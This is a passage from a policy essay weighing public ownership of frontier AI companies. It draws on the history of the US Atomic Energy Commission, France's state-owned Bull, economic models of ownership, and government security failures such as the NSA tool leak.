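Five civilians ran the Commission. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, eventually for staggered five-year terms, and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not hold other jobs. Nine outside advisers helped them with scientific questions, and a committee of military representatives could take disagreements to the service secretaries, who could pass them on to the president. When the Commission took over from the Army in January 1947, it had about 4,000 civil servants, while its contractors employed nearly 38,000 people.

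These rules protected the commissioners from commercial pressure better than from presidential pressure. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos, the Commission's scientific advisers and three of its five commissioners opposed a crash program to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Civilian possession of the weapons did not last either. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military held nearly all of them from the Eisenhower administration onward, though it still needed presidential authority to use them.

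A president who feared China could overrule the cautious experts of a public AI laboratory, as Truman overruled the Commission's.

### Why Congress let private companies in

By 1954 the monopoly had lost much of its purpose. The Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so secrecy no longer protected something only the United States had. In December 1953 President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, but the 1946 law largely prevented such sharing. American manufacturers wanted to build reactors, and many Republicans disliked the idea of a nationalized power industry. In June 1954 the Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to its grid, which added to the fear of falling behind.

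Eisenhower signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* on August 30. Companies could now own reactors under a federal license and patent civilian inventions, though for some years they might have to share the patents with competitors. The government still owned all the fissile fuel, which the act renamed "special nuclear material", and companies had to lease it from the Commission until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964.

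This was a compromise between public ownership and ordinary regulation. The government kept ownership of the material that could be made into a bomb and let private companies compete to build the reactors that used it.

### Whether the monopoly delayed nuclear power

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, answered proposals like Jennings's in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (The Hill, 2023). He argues that the Commission favored weapons over electricity, which nuclear power could eventually have made almost free, and that the Commission's environmental record then turned the public against nuclear energy.

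Erwin is right about the Commission's priorities. Congress had made civilian goals subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security", and the Commission acted on that. The American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to more than 1,000 in 1953. In those years, the Commission's most notable step toward civilian power was an experimental reactor in Idaho that lit four light bulbs in December 1951.

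It is much harder to show that a private industry would have moved faster. The first countries to supply nuclear electricity to a public grid had state monopolies too:

| Power station | Country | First supplied the grid | Owner of the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obninsk | Soviet Union | June 1954 | The state |
| Calder Hall | Britain | August 1956 | The state |
| Shippingport | United States | December 1957 | The Atomic Energy Commission |
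| Dresden | United States | 1960 | A private electricity company |

The Soviet station produced only about 5 megawatts, and Calder Hall's main purpose was to make plutonium for British bombs. So a state monopoly that put weapons first could still produce electricity before the more open American system did.

In 1951 the Commission gave several teams of American chemical and electricity companies access to its secret reactor data and asked whether they would invest. They reported that a reactor built only to generate electricity would not yet pay for itself, though one that also produced plutonium for sale to the government might. Nobody had long experience of how fuel, metal and coolant would behave inside a large power reactor, and the United States had plenty of cheap coal. When Shippingport opened, its electricity cost roughly ten times as much as power from a coal plant.

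The strongest evidence comes from after 1954, when Congress lifted the ban on private ownership and companies were still slow to build reactors, which suggests that the ban had not been the main obstacle. Most early projects needed government help with research or fuel. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised up to $500 million of public money per accident. No American company ordered a reactor on the expectation that it would produce cheaper power than coal without a subsidy until December 1963, and the manufacturer probably lost money on that one because it sold it at a fixed price.

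Britain had more reason to hurry because its coal was scarcer and more expensive, but its first generation of commercial reactors still produced electricity at a higher cost than new coal stations. Erwin's claim that nuclear power could have become nearly free is implausible because reactors cost money to build, even though their fuel is cheap.

The monopoly probably did some harm. Secrecy kept most engineers from working on atomic energy before the early 1950s, and uranium seemed so scarce that bombs took priority. Nobody can know what a more open program would have discovered. It seems plausible that the monopoly delayed progress by a few years, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that a thriving private industry would have developed without the ban.

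Erwin's other modern example is weaker. He says the Pentagon delayed the internet by as much as 17 years by restricting access to ARPANET, the computer network it had paid for. He dates the internet from January 1, 1983, when a common language linked the separate networks, but the Pentagon had also paid to develop that language.

### A promoter that was also the regulator

Under the 1954 Act, the Commission now had to encourage private companies to build reactors and also decide whether those reactors were safe. Rejecting a reactor on safety grounds could embarrass the Commission by slowing the industry it was supposed to create.

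The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build the experimental Fermi reactor near Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers said they did not have enough information to be confident it was safe. The Commission at first kept their report from the public, and it granted a construction permit that August. A labor union sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. The accident injured nobody, and the Commission had attached conditions to the permit, so it had not been simply reckless. Still, an agency with no stake in the industry's success would have found it easier to wait for more information.

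The Commission had a similar conflict over its own weapons tests. After tests in Nevada in 1953, thousands of sheep died in Utah. The Commission told the ranchers that fallout was not to blame, though some veterinarians who examined the animals had suspected radiation. Erwin's suggestion that the tests may have given the actor John Wayne cancer is not well supported, but his criticism of the Commission's honesty about testing is.

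In the AI break-ins of 2026, the companies decided what to disclose about their own failures. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same discretion, and it could also classify the evidence. Publicly owned AI companies therefore need an independent inspector at least as much as private ones do.

EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)* recounts that by the early 1970s critics were saying the Commission promoted nuclear energy at the expense of regulation and had inadequate reactor safety rules. Congress eventually broke it up. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and two successor agencies began work on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion, and the Department of Energy absorbed that agency in 1977.

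Erwin credits the new regulator with allowing most of America's current plants to be built, but the timing makes this doubtful. American electricity companies canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for decades. So companies had ordered the plants that opened in the new regulator's first 15 years while the old Commission still existed. Rising construction costs, slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt the industry afterwards, so the Commission's bad reputation can explain only part of the decline.

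Splitting an agency is fairly easy when private companies own the plants. It would be harder if the government owned the leading AI companies, because the regulator and the owner would still answer to the same president. A large government stake in the companies could create a milder form of the same conflict.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The atomic monopoly worked as a means of control because its key material was scarce. Making plutonium or enriched uranium took enormous plants that were hard to hide, and a country without the material could not build a bomb however good its physicists were. The Atomic Energy Commission could also recall a laboratory's uranium. A thief can copy an AI model's weights without removing the original, and nobody can recall the weights once a company has published them.

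The nearest equivalent to fissile material is the cluster of chips used for training. These clusters are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so a government can find them and could license or even own them. This is probably the most useful part of the analogy. But the same chips also do ordinary commercial work, and running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it. A government would have to control the chips before training, because controlling them afterward would do little about a model already in circulation.

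The rules on restricted data would work even less well for AI. By 1946 the government had paid for most of the important atomic research and already kept much of it secret. AI companies and universities have published many of their basic methods, and researchers in China and elsewhere use them every day. A new secrecy law might protect the latest training techniques and model weights, but it could not make the published methods secret.

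Ownership was also far simpler in 1946. The government was the only customer for atomic bombs, and it already owned the wartime plants. Much of the Act moved property from the Army to a civilian agency, and the compensation it promised was for things like patents and uranium. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would have to deal with shareholders and with huge numbers of customers who use the models to write software or answer questions. If it put defense first, as the Commission did, those customers would notice immediately, whereas nobody in 1947 had a nuclear power supply to lose.

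The Manhattan Project also had a clearer goal than AI developers have today. Its scientists knew from physics roughly what they were trying to build, and a test explosion would show whether they had succeeded. They were still unsure whether every part would work, and in 1944 they had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb. AI developers can't reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, and they often learn what it is good for from the people who use it. The wartime example would be more relevant if a government set a narrower target, such as a model that finds flaws in military software. It is less encouraging for an AI Manhattan Project that aims to build AGI, because researchers disagree about how to build it and how to tell whether they have succeeded.

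Power reactors are a better comparison than the bomb for most AI development. Engineers had several competing designs and did not know which would be safe, reliable and cheap enough for ordinary customers. Public money was essential, and the reactor at Shippingport grew out of the Navy's work on ship propulsion. But the Commission needed private manufacturers and electricity companies to find out which designs were worth building in large numbers.

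Some officials want to use what remains of the atomic program without repeating the monopoly. In July 2026 two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed a program in which the Energy Department's national laboratories would test the most advanced AI models for nuclear dangers, such as giving out sensitive weapons information. Their bill, described in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), would leave the companies in private hands.

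## France's state-owned computer maker and the economics of ownership

The Atomic Energy Commission sold very little to the public, so it had little business to lose to competitors. A nationalized OpenAI or Anthropic would have millions of customers and several competitors. France has owned a company that also had to compete for customers, the computer maker Bull. The French government set out to create a national computer industry in 1966, nationalized Bull in 1982, rescued it several times, sold it in the 1990s and bought it back in March 2026.

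Opponents of public ownership say that state companies waste money and innovate slowly. Khanna (2026) makes the second claim in *Who should own AI?*, though he concedes that nationalizing the leading AI laboratories might produce safer AI. He thinks that AI would very likely also be slower and less capable. Bull's history supports the charge of waste better than the charge of slow innovation.

### The Plan Calcul

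In 1964 General Electric bought a majority of Bull, then France's largest computer manufacturer, and then dropped two of Bull's machines. The US government also refused export licenses for powerful computers that France's atomic agency wanted to use to develop a hydrogen bomb. These decisions alarmed President Charles de Gaulle's government, and in July 1966 he approved the Plan Calcul, a program to build a computer industry that did not depend on the United States.

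The Compagnie Internationale d'Informatique (CII), the company at the center of the plan, belonged to private French electronics groups, not the state. The government subsidized it from 1967, spent more than $100 million on the plan in five years and steered public agencies toward CII's large computers. CII began by building an American design under license. By 1971 it was selling its own large machine, the Iris 80, which performed about as well as some of IBM's, but it sold only about a hundred of them. It eventually sold nearly 8,000 of its much smaller and cheaper Mitra 15, in a part of the market that the government had largely left to competition.

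IBM had more than half the market in almost every European country, so it could spread the cost of new designs over far more customers than CII could. CII therefore joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in an alliance called Unidata, which shipped its first computers in 1974. That year Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a strong opponent of the Plan Calcul, became president. One of CII's shareholders also objected to Siemens's influence. The alliance collapsed, and in 1976 CII merged into Honeywell-Bull, a company with a large American shareholder.

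The plan had more success with research. It created the institute now called Inria, which remains one of Europe's main centers for computer science, and paid for a lot of teaching. The plan is a rather weak test of nationalization because CII was a subsidized private company. It is better evidence that a long technical program can lose its support when a new president takes office.

### Nationalization and the rescues

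President François Mitterrand's Socialist government nationalized Bull in 1982, along with several of France's largest industrial groups and most of its banks. Bull made money in some of the following years, but it earned its last net profit as a state company in 1988. In December 1989 it bought Zenith Data Systems, an American maker of personal computers, shortly before a fierce price war. By late 1993 Bull had lost 15 billion francs in three years, according to Marshall's *EC opens inquiry into Bull state aid*.

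The European Commission polices government subsidies that distort competition in Europe. Its *Commission Decision of 12 October 1994 concerning the grant of State aid* (1994) reports that Bull's sales fell from 35 billion francs in 1990 to 30 billion in 1992. By the end of 1992 Bull had hardly any capital left. It owed more than 10 billion francs, about 27 times its shareholders' funds, and for three years it had not earned enough to pay its interest. It had paid no dividend since the state acquired it.

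The whole industry was struggling. IBM and Digital Equipment, another American manufacturer, also lost money in 1991 and 1992. But each generated enough cash to pay for its own investments in two of the three years from 1990 to 1992, while Bull depended on new capital from its owners.

Most of that capital came from the state. The Commission had approved 4 billion francs of capital injections in 1992. France advanced another 2.5 billion in February 1993, before Bull had an agreed restructuring plan. In December it decided to add 8.6 billion and paid 5.5 billion of this immediately, without waiting for the Commission's permission. The two 1993 decisions totaled 11.1 billion francs, about €1.7 billion.

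Bull's private shareholders were more careful. IBM put in no new money and let its stake shrink from 5.68 percent to 2.1 percent. The Japanese company NEC paid 379 million francs to keep its 4.4 percent, but the Commission noted that NEC had an unusual reason to stay, since the stake helped it win European public contracts. The Commission eventually authorized the aid, according to CORDIS's *Commission approves State aid for Groupe Bull*. France then privatized Bull between 1995 and 1997.

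France rescued Bull again after privatizing it, lending it €450 million in 2001 and 2002. Bull had invested heavily in internet technology before the crash of the early 2000s, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 December 2004 on the State aid* (2005) attributes its troubles partly to poor technological choices. Agence Europe's *Green light to aid for Bull* (2002) reports that the Commission allowed the aid as a one-off loan because Bull had already used up its right to restructuring aid until the end of 2004.

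Bull missed the June 17, 2003 deadline to repay the loan, and the Commission took France to court. France then offered to pay Bull €517 million, the amount of the loan plus interest, once Bull had repaid it. In return, Bull would give France 23.5 percent of its pretax profits for eight years, which French officials expected to be worth €50 million to €60 million. France in effect forgave about 90 percent of the debt while owning only 2.9 percent of the company. The payment could not begin until December 31, 2004, when the ban on further aid ended.

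The technology company Atos bought Bull in 2014, got into financial trouble and sold the business to the French state on March 31, 2026. The Brussels Times' *French Government completes buyout of Atos’ strategic operations* puts the value at €404 million and reports that the state bought Bull partly because its supercomputers support France's nuclear deterrent. The €404 million includes €104 million in additional payments that may never fall due, according to ChannelNews' *L’État finalise le rachat de Bull et sécurise un actif clé*. Bull had about 3,000 employees, sales of roughly €720 million in 2025 and the only supercomputer factory in Europe.

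Bull has done well since the state bought it. In October, Boursorama's *Supercalculateurs* (2026) reported that the company had doubled its factory's capacity. But Bull had already built JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations per second), while Atos owned the company. A few months of state ownership can't show much about whether it helps or harms the business.

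### The soft budget constraint

Bull had a problem that the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the "soft budget constraint" around 1980, when he was studying state companies in communist countries. A company with this problem can expect somebody to cover its losses, so its managers have less reason to control costs or abandon a bad project.

Rescues can happen even when the owner acts sensibly at every step. Suppose a new computer will cost €100 million to design and another €40 million to finish, and will then earn €60 million. Nobody should start this project, because it loses €80 million. But once the company has spent the first €100 million, finishing the computer earns €20 million more than it costs, so a sensible owner will pay for it. Managers who understand this can start the project anyway.

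A private owner may also be tempted to rescue a failing company, but it may run out of money, and outside lenders can refuse to help. A government can raise taxes, and it also cares about factory towns and votes. France told the European Commission in 1994 that rescuing Bull was cheaper than closing it, because the state would have had to pay all the company's debts if it closed. The Commission answered that shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and that France was mixing its role as an owner with its responsibility for social policy. The Commission was right about the accounting, but governments find it hard to let their own companies fail because they have both roles.

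The French state did not rescue Goupil, a smaller, private French manufacturer that sold personal computers mainly to government agencies. Goupil went bankrupt in June 1991 with debts of 700 million francs, while the state was putting billions into Bull.

Public ownership is only one cause of soft budgets. France rescued Bull in the 2000s when it was a private company, just as the United States rescued the insurer AIG in 2008. The owners of a private AI company could come to expect a rescue too, especially if the armed forces depended on its models. Ownership probably doesn't explain why Bull fell behind, since private competitors also did badly in the same years. Nixdorf in Germany had to sell itself to Siemens, and Wang in the United States filed for bankruptcy in 1992. State ownership better explains how much Bull's decline cost French taxpayers.

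### How state companies compare with private ones

One company can't show whether state ownership generally hurts performance. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed the research on privatization in *From State to Market* (2001) and concluded that private companies were usually more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Three of the studies they summarized followed about 200 companies from a few years before privatization to a few years after. Average profits rose from about 9 percent of sales to about 13 percent, and roughly two-thirds of the companies became more profitable.

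Kathryn Dewenter and Paul Malatesta (2001) compared state and private companies on *Fortune* magazine's lists of the 500 largest companies outside the United States in 1975, 1985 and 1995. The state companies were significantly less profitable, carried more debt and used more workers for the same sales. Dewenter and Malatesta also followed 63 companies that governments had sold, and found that much of the improvement in profits came in the three years before the sale. This is hard to explain if performance depends simply on who owns a company. The prospect of privatization could have pushed managers to improve, or governments could be able to make companies efficient when they want to.

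Selection bias makes it difficult to compare state-owned and private companies. Governments often take over companies because they are failing, so a sample of state companies will include many that would have done badly under any owner. When governments privatize, they tend to sell the most attractive companies first, which makes private ownership look better than it is. Comparing companies before and after a sale avoids some of this bias, but researchers can mistake an economic boom for an effect of the sale. Profit is also an incomplete measure, since a state company may deliberately keep prices low or preserve jobs. Still, the evidence for higher costs under state ownership is fairly strong, because studies with different weaknesses have produced similar results.

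The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Lily Fang, Josh Lerner and Chaopeng Wu (2017) found that Chinese state companies produced more patents after privatization, particularly in cities that protected intellectual property well. Federico Munari and Maurizio Sobrero found that 35 European companies spent less on research after privatization but got more patents from that spending. Stefano Clò, Massimo Florio and Francesco Rentocchini (2020) found that the relationship between state ownership and patenting among telephone companies depended on how well the country was governed. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in AI, because companies keep many of their best methods secret.

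Adam Thierer makes a broader argument in an essay for the R Street Institute. He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and customers decide which survive. Officials who owned the companies would have to choose the technical approaches themselves. He also quotes the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which has reported that politically motivated interference makes state companies less efficient. The discovery argument is persuasive against merging all the AI laboratories into one, but weaker against nationalizing one company out of five, because the other four would keep trying different ideas.

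Airbus is the best-known counterexample. The French and West German governments launched it in 1969 to compete with American aircraft manufacturers, and state-owned companies in France and later Spain built much of each aircraft. In the mid-1970s Airbus went more than a year with almost no orders. Private investors might well have given up, but the governments kept paying, and by the early 2000s Airbus was delivering more airliners than Boeing.

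This patience looks much like the soft budget constraint that kept Bull in business. Airbus did better partly because it had several governments behind it and sold from the beginning to airlines that could buy American aircraft instead. It also had a fairly stable product to improve, since airlines fly the same design for decades. Computers went out of date in a few years, and leading AI models now do so within months. Airbus therefore shows that a state can build a competitive high-technology company, but in an industry where patience is likely to be more useful than in AI.

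### A model of public and private ownership

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents a model of when the lower costs of private companies are worth having, with prisons as the example. A government's contract with a private prison company can specify the number of cells, but the government can't foresee every way the company might save money, such as hiring cheaper guards. The prison's owner decides what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover.

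In the model, a manager puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves *c(e)* but does hidden harm *b(e)*, which both sides can see but neither could prove in court. Work on quality adds *β(i)*. Society's total gain, compared with the basic service in the contract, is

*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anybody, so it keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm. It earns nothing extra for better quality unless the government agrees to pay, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split that gain equally. The private owner therefore maximizes

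*c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government counts the hidden harm before it approves a saving, which protects the public. But it can also replace the manager and still use some of the manager's ideas. The parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gains that the government can't obtain without this particular manager. The manager receives half of that share and so maximizes

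*(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*.

The private owner cuts costs too much, while the public manager does too little cost-cutting and too little work on quality. Which is worse depends on the size of each effect. Suppose that cost-cutting saves *4√e* and does hidden harm of *k√e*, that work on quality adds *4√i*, and that *λ* is 0.5. A larger *k* means more hidden harm for each unit saved.

The private owner cuts costs until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of money, at *e* = 4. It keeps half the gain from improving quality, so it stops at *i* = 1. It saves 8, adds 4 in quality, uses 5 in effort and does harm of *2k*, so society gains *7 − 2k*. The public manager keeps only a quarter of any gain, so it stops at *e* = *((4 − k)/8)²* and *i* = ¼, and society gains *1.75 + 7(4 − k)²/64*.

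| Hidden harm (*k*) | Gain under private ownership | Gain under public ownership | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.73 | 6.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 4.25 |

Private ownership is much better when the hidden harm is small, and public ownership is better once *k* passes about 2.5. At *k* = 1 the private company even provides higher quality overall, because its improvements outweigh the harm from its savings. At *k* = 3 the harm outweighs the improvements and quality falls below the basic service. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm rises at least in proportion to effort. The square root departs from this to keep the arithmetic simple, but for *k* below 4 the incentives distort effort in the same directions.)

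Hart and colleagues assume that the government can replace a public manager more easily than a private one. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* proposes instead to derive public managers' weak incentives from their lack of control and the softer budgets that result. On that view, Bull's rescues and its managers' weak incentives would both stem from the managers' lack of control.

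### Safety as the quality that contracts miss

For an AI company, cost-cutting includes saving time. Anthropic saved time by producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and OpenAI did so when its staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. The hidden harm is the added risk to outsiders such as Hugging Face. If that risk is large and nobody can write rules against it in advance, the model supports public ownership on safety grounds. Hart and colleagues exclude cases where cost-cutting does more harm than it saves. A catastrophe caused by a skipped test would be such a case, and including it would strengthen the argument for public ownership.

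But the model also treats regulation as an incomplete contract, so any harm a regulator can specify and check no longer counts as hidden. A license that covered training and testing would lower *k*, perhaps below the level at which public ownership becomes better. It is hard, however, to write a rule against rewarding an AI model for the wrong behavior, since developers often can't recognize that behavior themselves. The stronger case for public ownership therefore depends on how much of the danger regulators can't remove.

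Public managers in the model are also less inventive, producing half as much quality improvement as the private owner in the worked example. A public laboratory might therefore be less likely than a private one to skip a safety test, but also less likely to invent a better one. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger in AI.

The economic model assumes a single buyer, the government, which fits AI companies badly because Anthropic and OpenAI sell to customers who can leave. Hart and colleagues explain that competition gives private suppliers the right incentives when customers can judge quality. Users notice when an AI model writes bad code, but competition doesn't prevent careless testing in the same way, because most of the people at risk are not customers.

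The basic model also assumes that the government wants what is best for the public. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who serve themselves. A politician who takes bribes will privatize too much, because a buyer will pay more for a company than a manager will pay for a job that the government can take away. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will instead keep too much in state hands. Neither case covers a government that is rushing for military reasons and might approve the dangerous shortcuts itself.

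### National laboratories at civil-service pay

Schneier and Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies failed in the financial markets. They argue that this could happen because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and perform much like one another, while Chinese and open competitors give similar ones away. Their plan would split each company between national laboratories, which would develop the models, and public utilities, perhaps local or regional, which would run the data centers. The laboratories would aim to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI, and would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public.

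Buying the companies after they fail would answer the common objection about price, since they would be much cheaper. It also invites a soft budget constraint. If investors believe that Washington will rescue the companies, they will lend more freely beforehand. Schneier and Sanders rule out a golden parachute for executives or investors. That would help if a government kept to it, but France's experience with Bull suggests that doing so takes unusual discipline.

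They also want pay in line with the civil service, and accept that dissatisfied employees would leave. The top salary on the main federal pay scale was a little under $200,000 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, which is more than seven times as much, excluding salaries. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million.

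In the ownership model, strict pay limits would act much like a lower *λ*, because researchers would receive less of what their ideas were worth. With *λ* at zero, the public manager in the worked example makes no improvements, and public ownership becomes better only when *k* reaches 3.5, compared with about 1.3 when *λ* is 1. So the case for a public laboratory depends heavily on whether it can reward the people it most needs. The model leaves out curiosity and public spirit, which motivate many researchers, so it overstates the damage from a pay limit.

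Money is not the only thing that attracts researchers. The UK AI Security Institute advertises research jobs at up to about £145,000 and has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it needs far fewer researchers than a company that trains frontier models, and it offers them the chance to test everyone's models on behalf of a government, which the companies can't.

OpenAI's history gives more reason to doubt the plan. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The episode showed how quickly a laboratory's staff can threaten to move together, although public ownership was not at issue and the employees had several motives, including loyalty and a planned sale of their shares. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a government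 that bought OpenAI would get the model weights and contracts but could lose the researchers.

Schneier and Sanders reasonably reply that salaries would fall if the AI boom ended, leaving some researchers with nowhere better to go. But Google would probably still be hiring, because its advertising business can pay for AI research through a slump. A pay limit would do the least harm if the whole industry had collapsed and the most if only one or two companies had.

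Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle to any public AI program. He has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry. He gives no pay figures, but he argues that talent will keep leaving for private companies unless a government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. He also points out that contractors run the Energy Department's laboratories. Oak Ridge's staff, for example, work for a contractor called UT-Battelle and are not civil servants. Schneier and Sanders's pay rule would therefore be stricter than the practice of the laboratories they want to imitate, and dropping it would probably improve their plan.

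### Apertus and the public option

A government can also build its own models and leave existing companies in private hands. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, call this a public option. They want publicly owned data centers and models alongside private ones, and they want the private industry regulated like public utilities. Government experts who built models themselves would be better at judging what contractors offered. Sitaraman and Pascal also expect such a program to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff", a phrase that Lockwood calls nonsensical when applied to AI.

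Switzerland has tried a version of this. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. They published the model's weights, training data and methods, and excluded from the data websites whose owners had objected to AI training. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion fragments of text in more than 1,000 languages.

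Apertus performed respectably against other open models of its size but was well behind the best commercial ones. The usual rule of thumb puts its training at about 6 × 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Apertus shows that public institutions can train a useful and unusually transparent model without buying a company. It provides little evidence of whether they could run a frontier laboratory, which they were not trying to do.

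Governments spend far less on AI computing than private companies do. The American government's National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing power and data, but Sitaraman and Pascal complain that it is small and depends on private companies. Europe is spending more. 24matins' *Bull livrera LUMI-AI, un supercalculateur européen en Finlande de 387,8 millions d'euros* (2026) reports Bull's announcement of a €387.8 million order for a machine that should multiply the AI capacity of its Finnish site by ten. That is about 1 percent of what Anthropic has to pay for computing in an average year under the contracts it can't cancel.

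A public option of this size could serve universities and government offices and give officials some independent knowledge of how models work. It would avoid most of the risk of damaging a successful company. But OpenAI and Anthropic would be as free as before to take shortcuts, so anyone who wants public ownership for safety reasons would still need a regulator.

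## The leak of the NSA's hacking tools

Someone who accepts that a state would run an AI company less efficiently may still want the state to own one, because they think states are better at keeping dangerous things from thieves and rival powers. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project relies partly on this claim. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, is a good test of the claim because few organizations know more about breaking into computers. Yet in 2016, unidentified people offered the NSA's hacking tools for sale.

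### How the tools escaped

Many hacking tools contain an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to get into a computer. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is especially valuable because no patch exists for it. The NSA looked for such flaws in widely used products and kept some secret so it could use them to spy.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some older tools and tried to auction more, according to the security company mnemonic (2017). The auction failed. On Good Friday in April 2017, the group gave away a large collection of tools for attacking Microsoft Windows (Roberts, 2017). One researcher counted more than 20 exploits in the collection (IBTimes UK, 2017).

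The most damaging exploit was EternalBlue. It attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and it could take over a computer without a password or any action by the user. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that the NSA had used EternalBlue for five years and that a former official called the resulting intelligence "unreal". The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak. It could perhaps have warned Microsoft in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers first appeared, but outsiders don't know when the NSA realized that this tool was missing.

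Criminals and foreign governments quickly picked up the tools. By April 25, eleven days after the release, DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same collection, was on more than 200,000 computers, according to the security company mnemonic. On May 12, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. British hospitals canceled some 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to its health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage reached $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

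NotPetya followed on June 27. The United States and Britain attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the total damage exceeded $10 billion by common estimates. The NSA's tools accounted for only part of the damage, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. Many of WannaCry's victims could have protected themselves by installing the patch.

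Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017) relays a New York Times report that, after 15 months of work, the NSA and the FBI still did not know whether a hacker, an insider or both had taken the tools. The authorities had arrested three NSA employees since 2015 for removing classified files. The culprit's identity is still not public.

The CIA had a similar loss in the same period. A former employee, Joshua Schulte, gave much of its hacking arsenal to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in March 2017. The CIA's review concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had quietly passed the files to a foreign government. The records of states and companies are therefore hard to compare, since the most successful thefts from either may still be secret.

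The EternalBlue case also raises the question of what a state would do with a dangerous AI model before the model leaked. The NSA is supposed to protect American computers as well as spy on foreign ones, but for five years it left a serious flaw in American computers because the flaw was useful. The White House defended this kind of choice after WannaCry. Its homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said the United States was "extremely careful" about the flaws it knew of (Fortune, 2017).

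A public laboratory whose model could find thousands of flaws would face that choice much more often. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to such a model so they could fix their software, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Anthropic had a commercial interest in looking responsible, but an intelligence agency might well have shared less.

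### Los Alamos and the personnel office

Los Alamos was about as well guarded as a laboratory can be, on an isolated plateau in New Mexico with fences, armed guards and censors who read the mail. At least four people who worked there still passed information to the Soviet Union. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

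None of the spies had to break in. The Army had relied on British assurances about Fuchs, who knew the bomb's design because he had worked on it. The secrecy kept Germany from learning much, but it failed against the Soviet Union, an ally whose sympathizers were already on the staff.

The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's employment records, was much easier to break into. In 2015 the agency disclosed that hackers had taken data from the background investigations of 21.5 million people, and about 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials suspected China. The hackers had used a contractor's login, and the agency's inspector general had been warning about weak security for years. The stolen files included forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. Such information is nearly ideal for a spy agency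 looking for people to bribe or blackmail.

These cases show that state custody can fail, but not that it fails more often than private custody. The NSA and Los Alamos attracted more capable spies than most companies face, and governments rarely publicize the attacks they stop. The personnel office case shows that a government's best security experts do not protect all of its agencies equally well. This is important for nationalization because an AI laboratory's security would depend on which part of the government ran it.

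### RAND's five security levels

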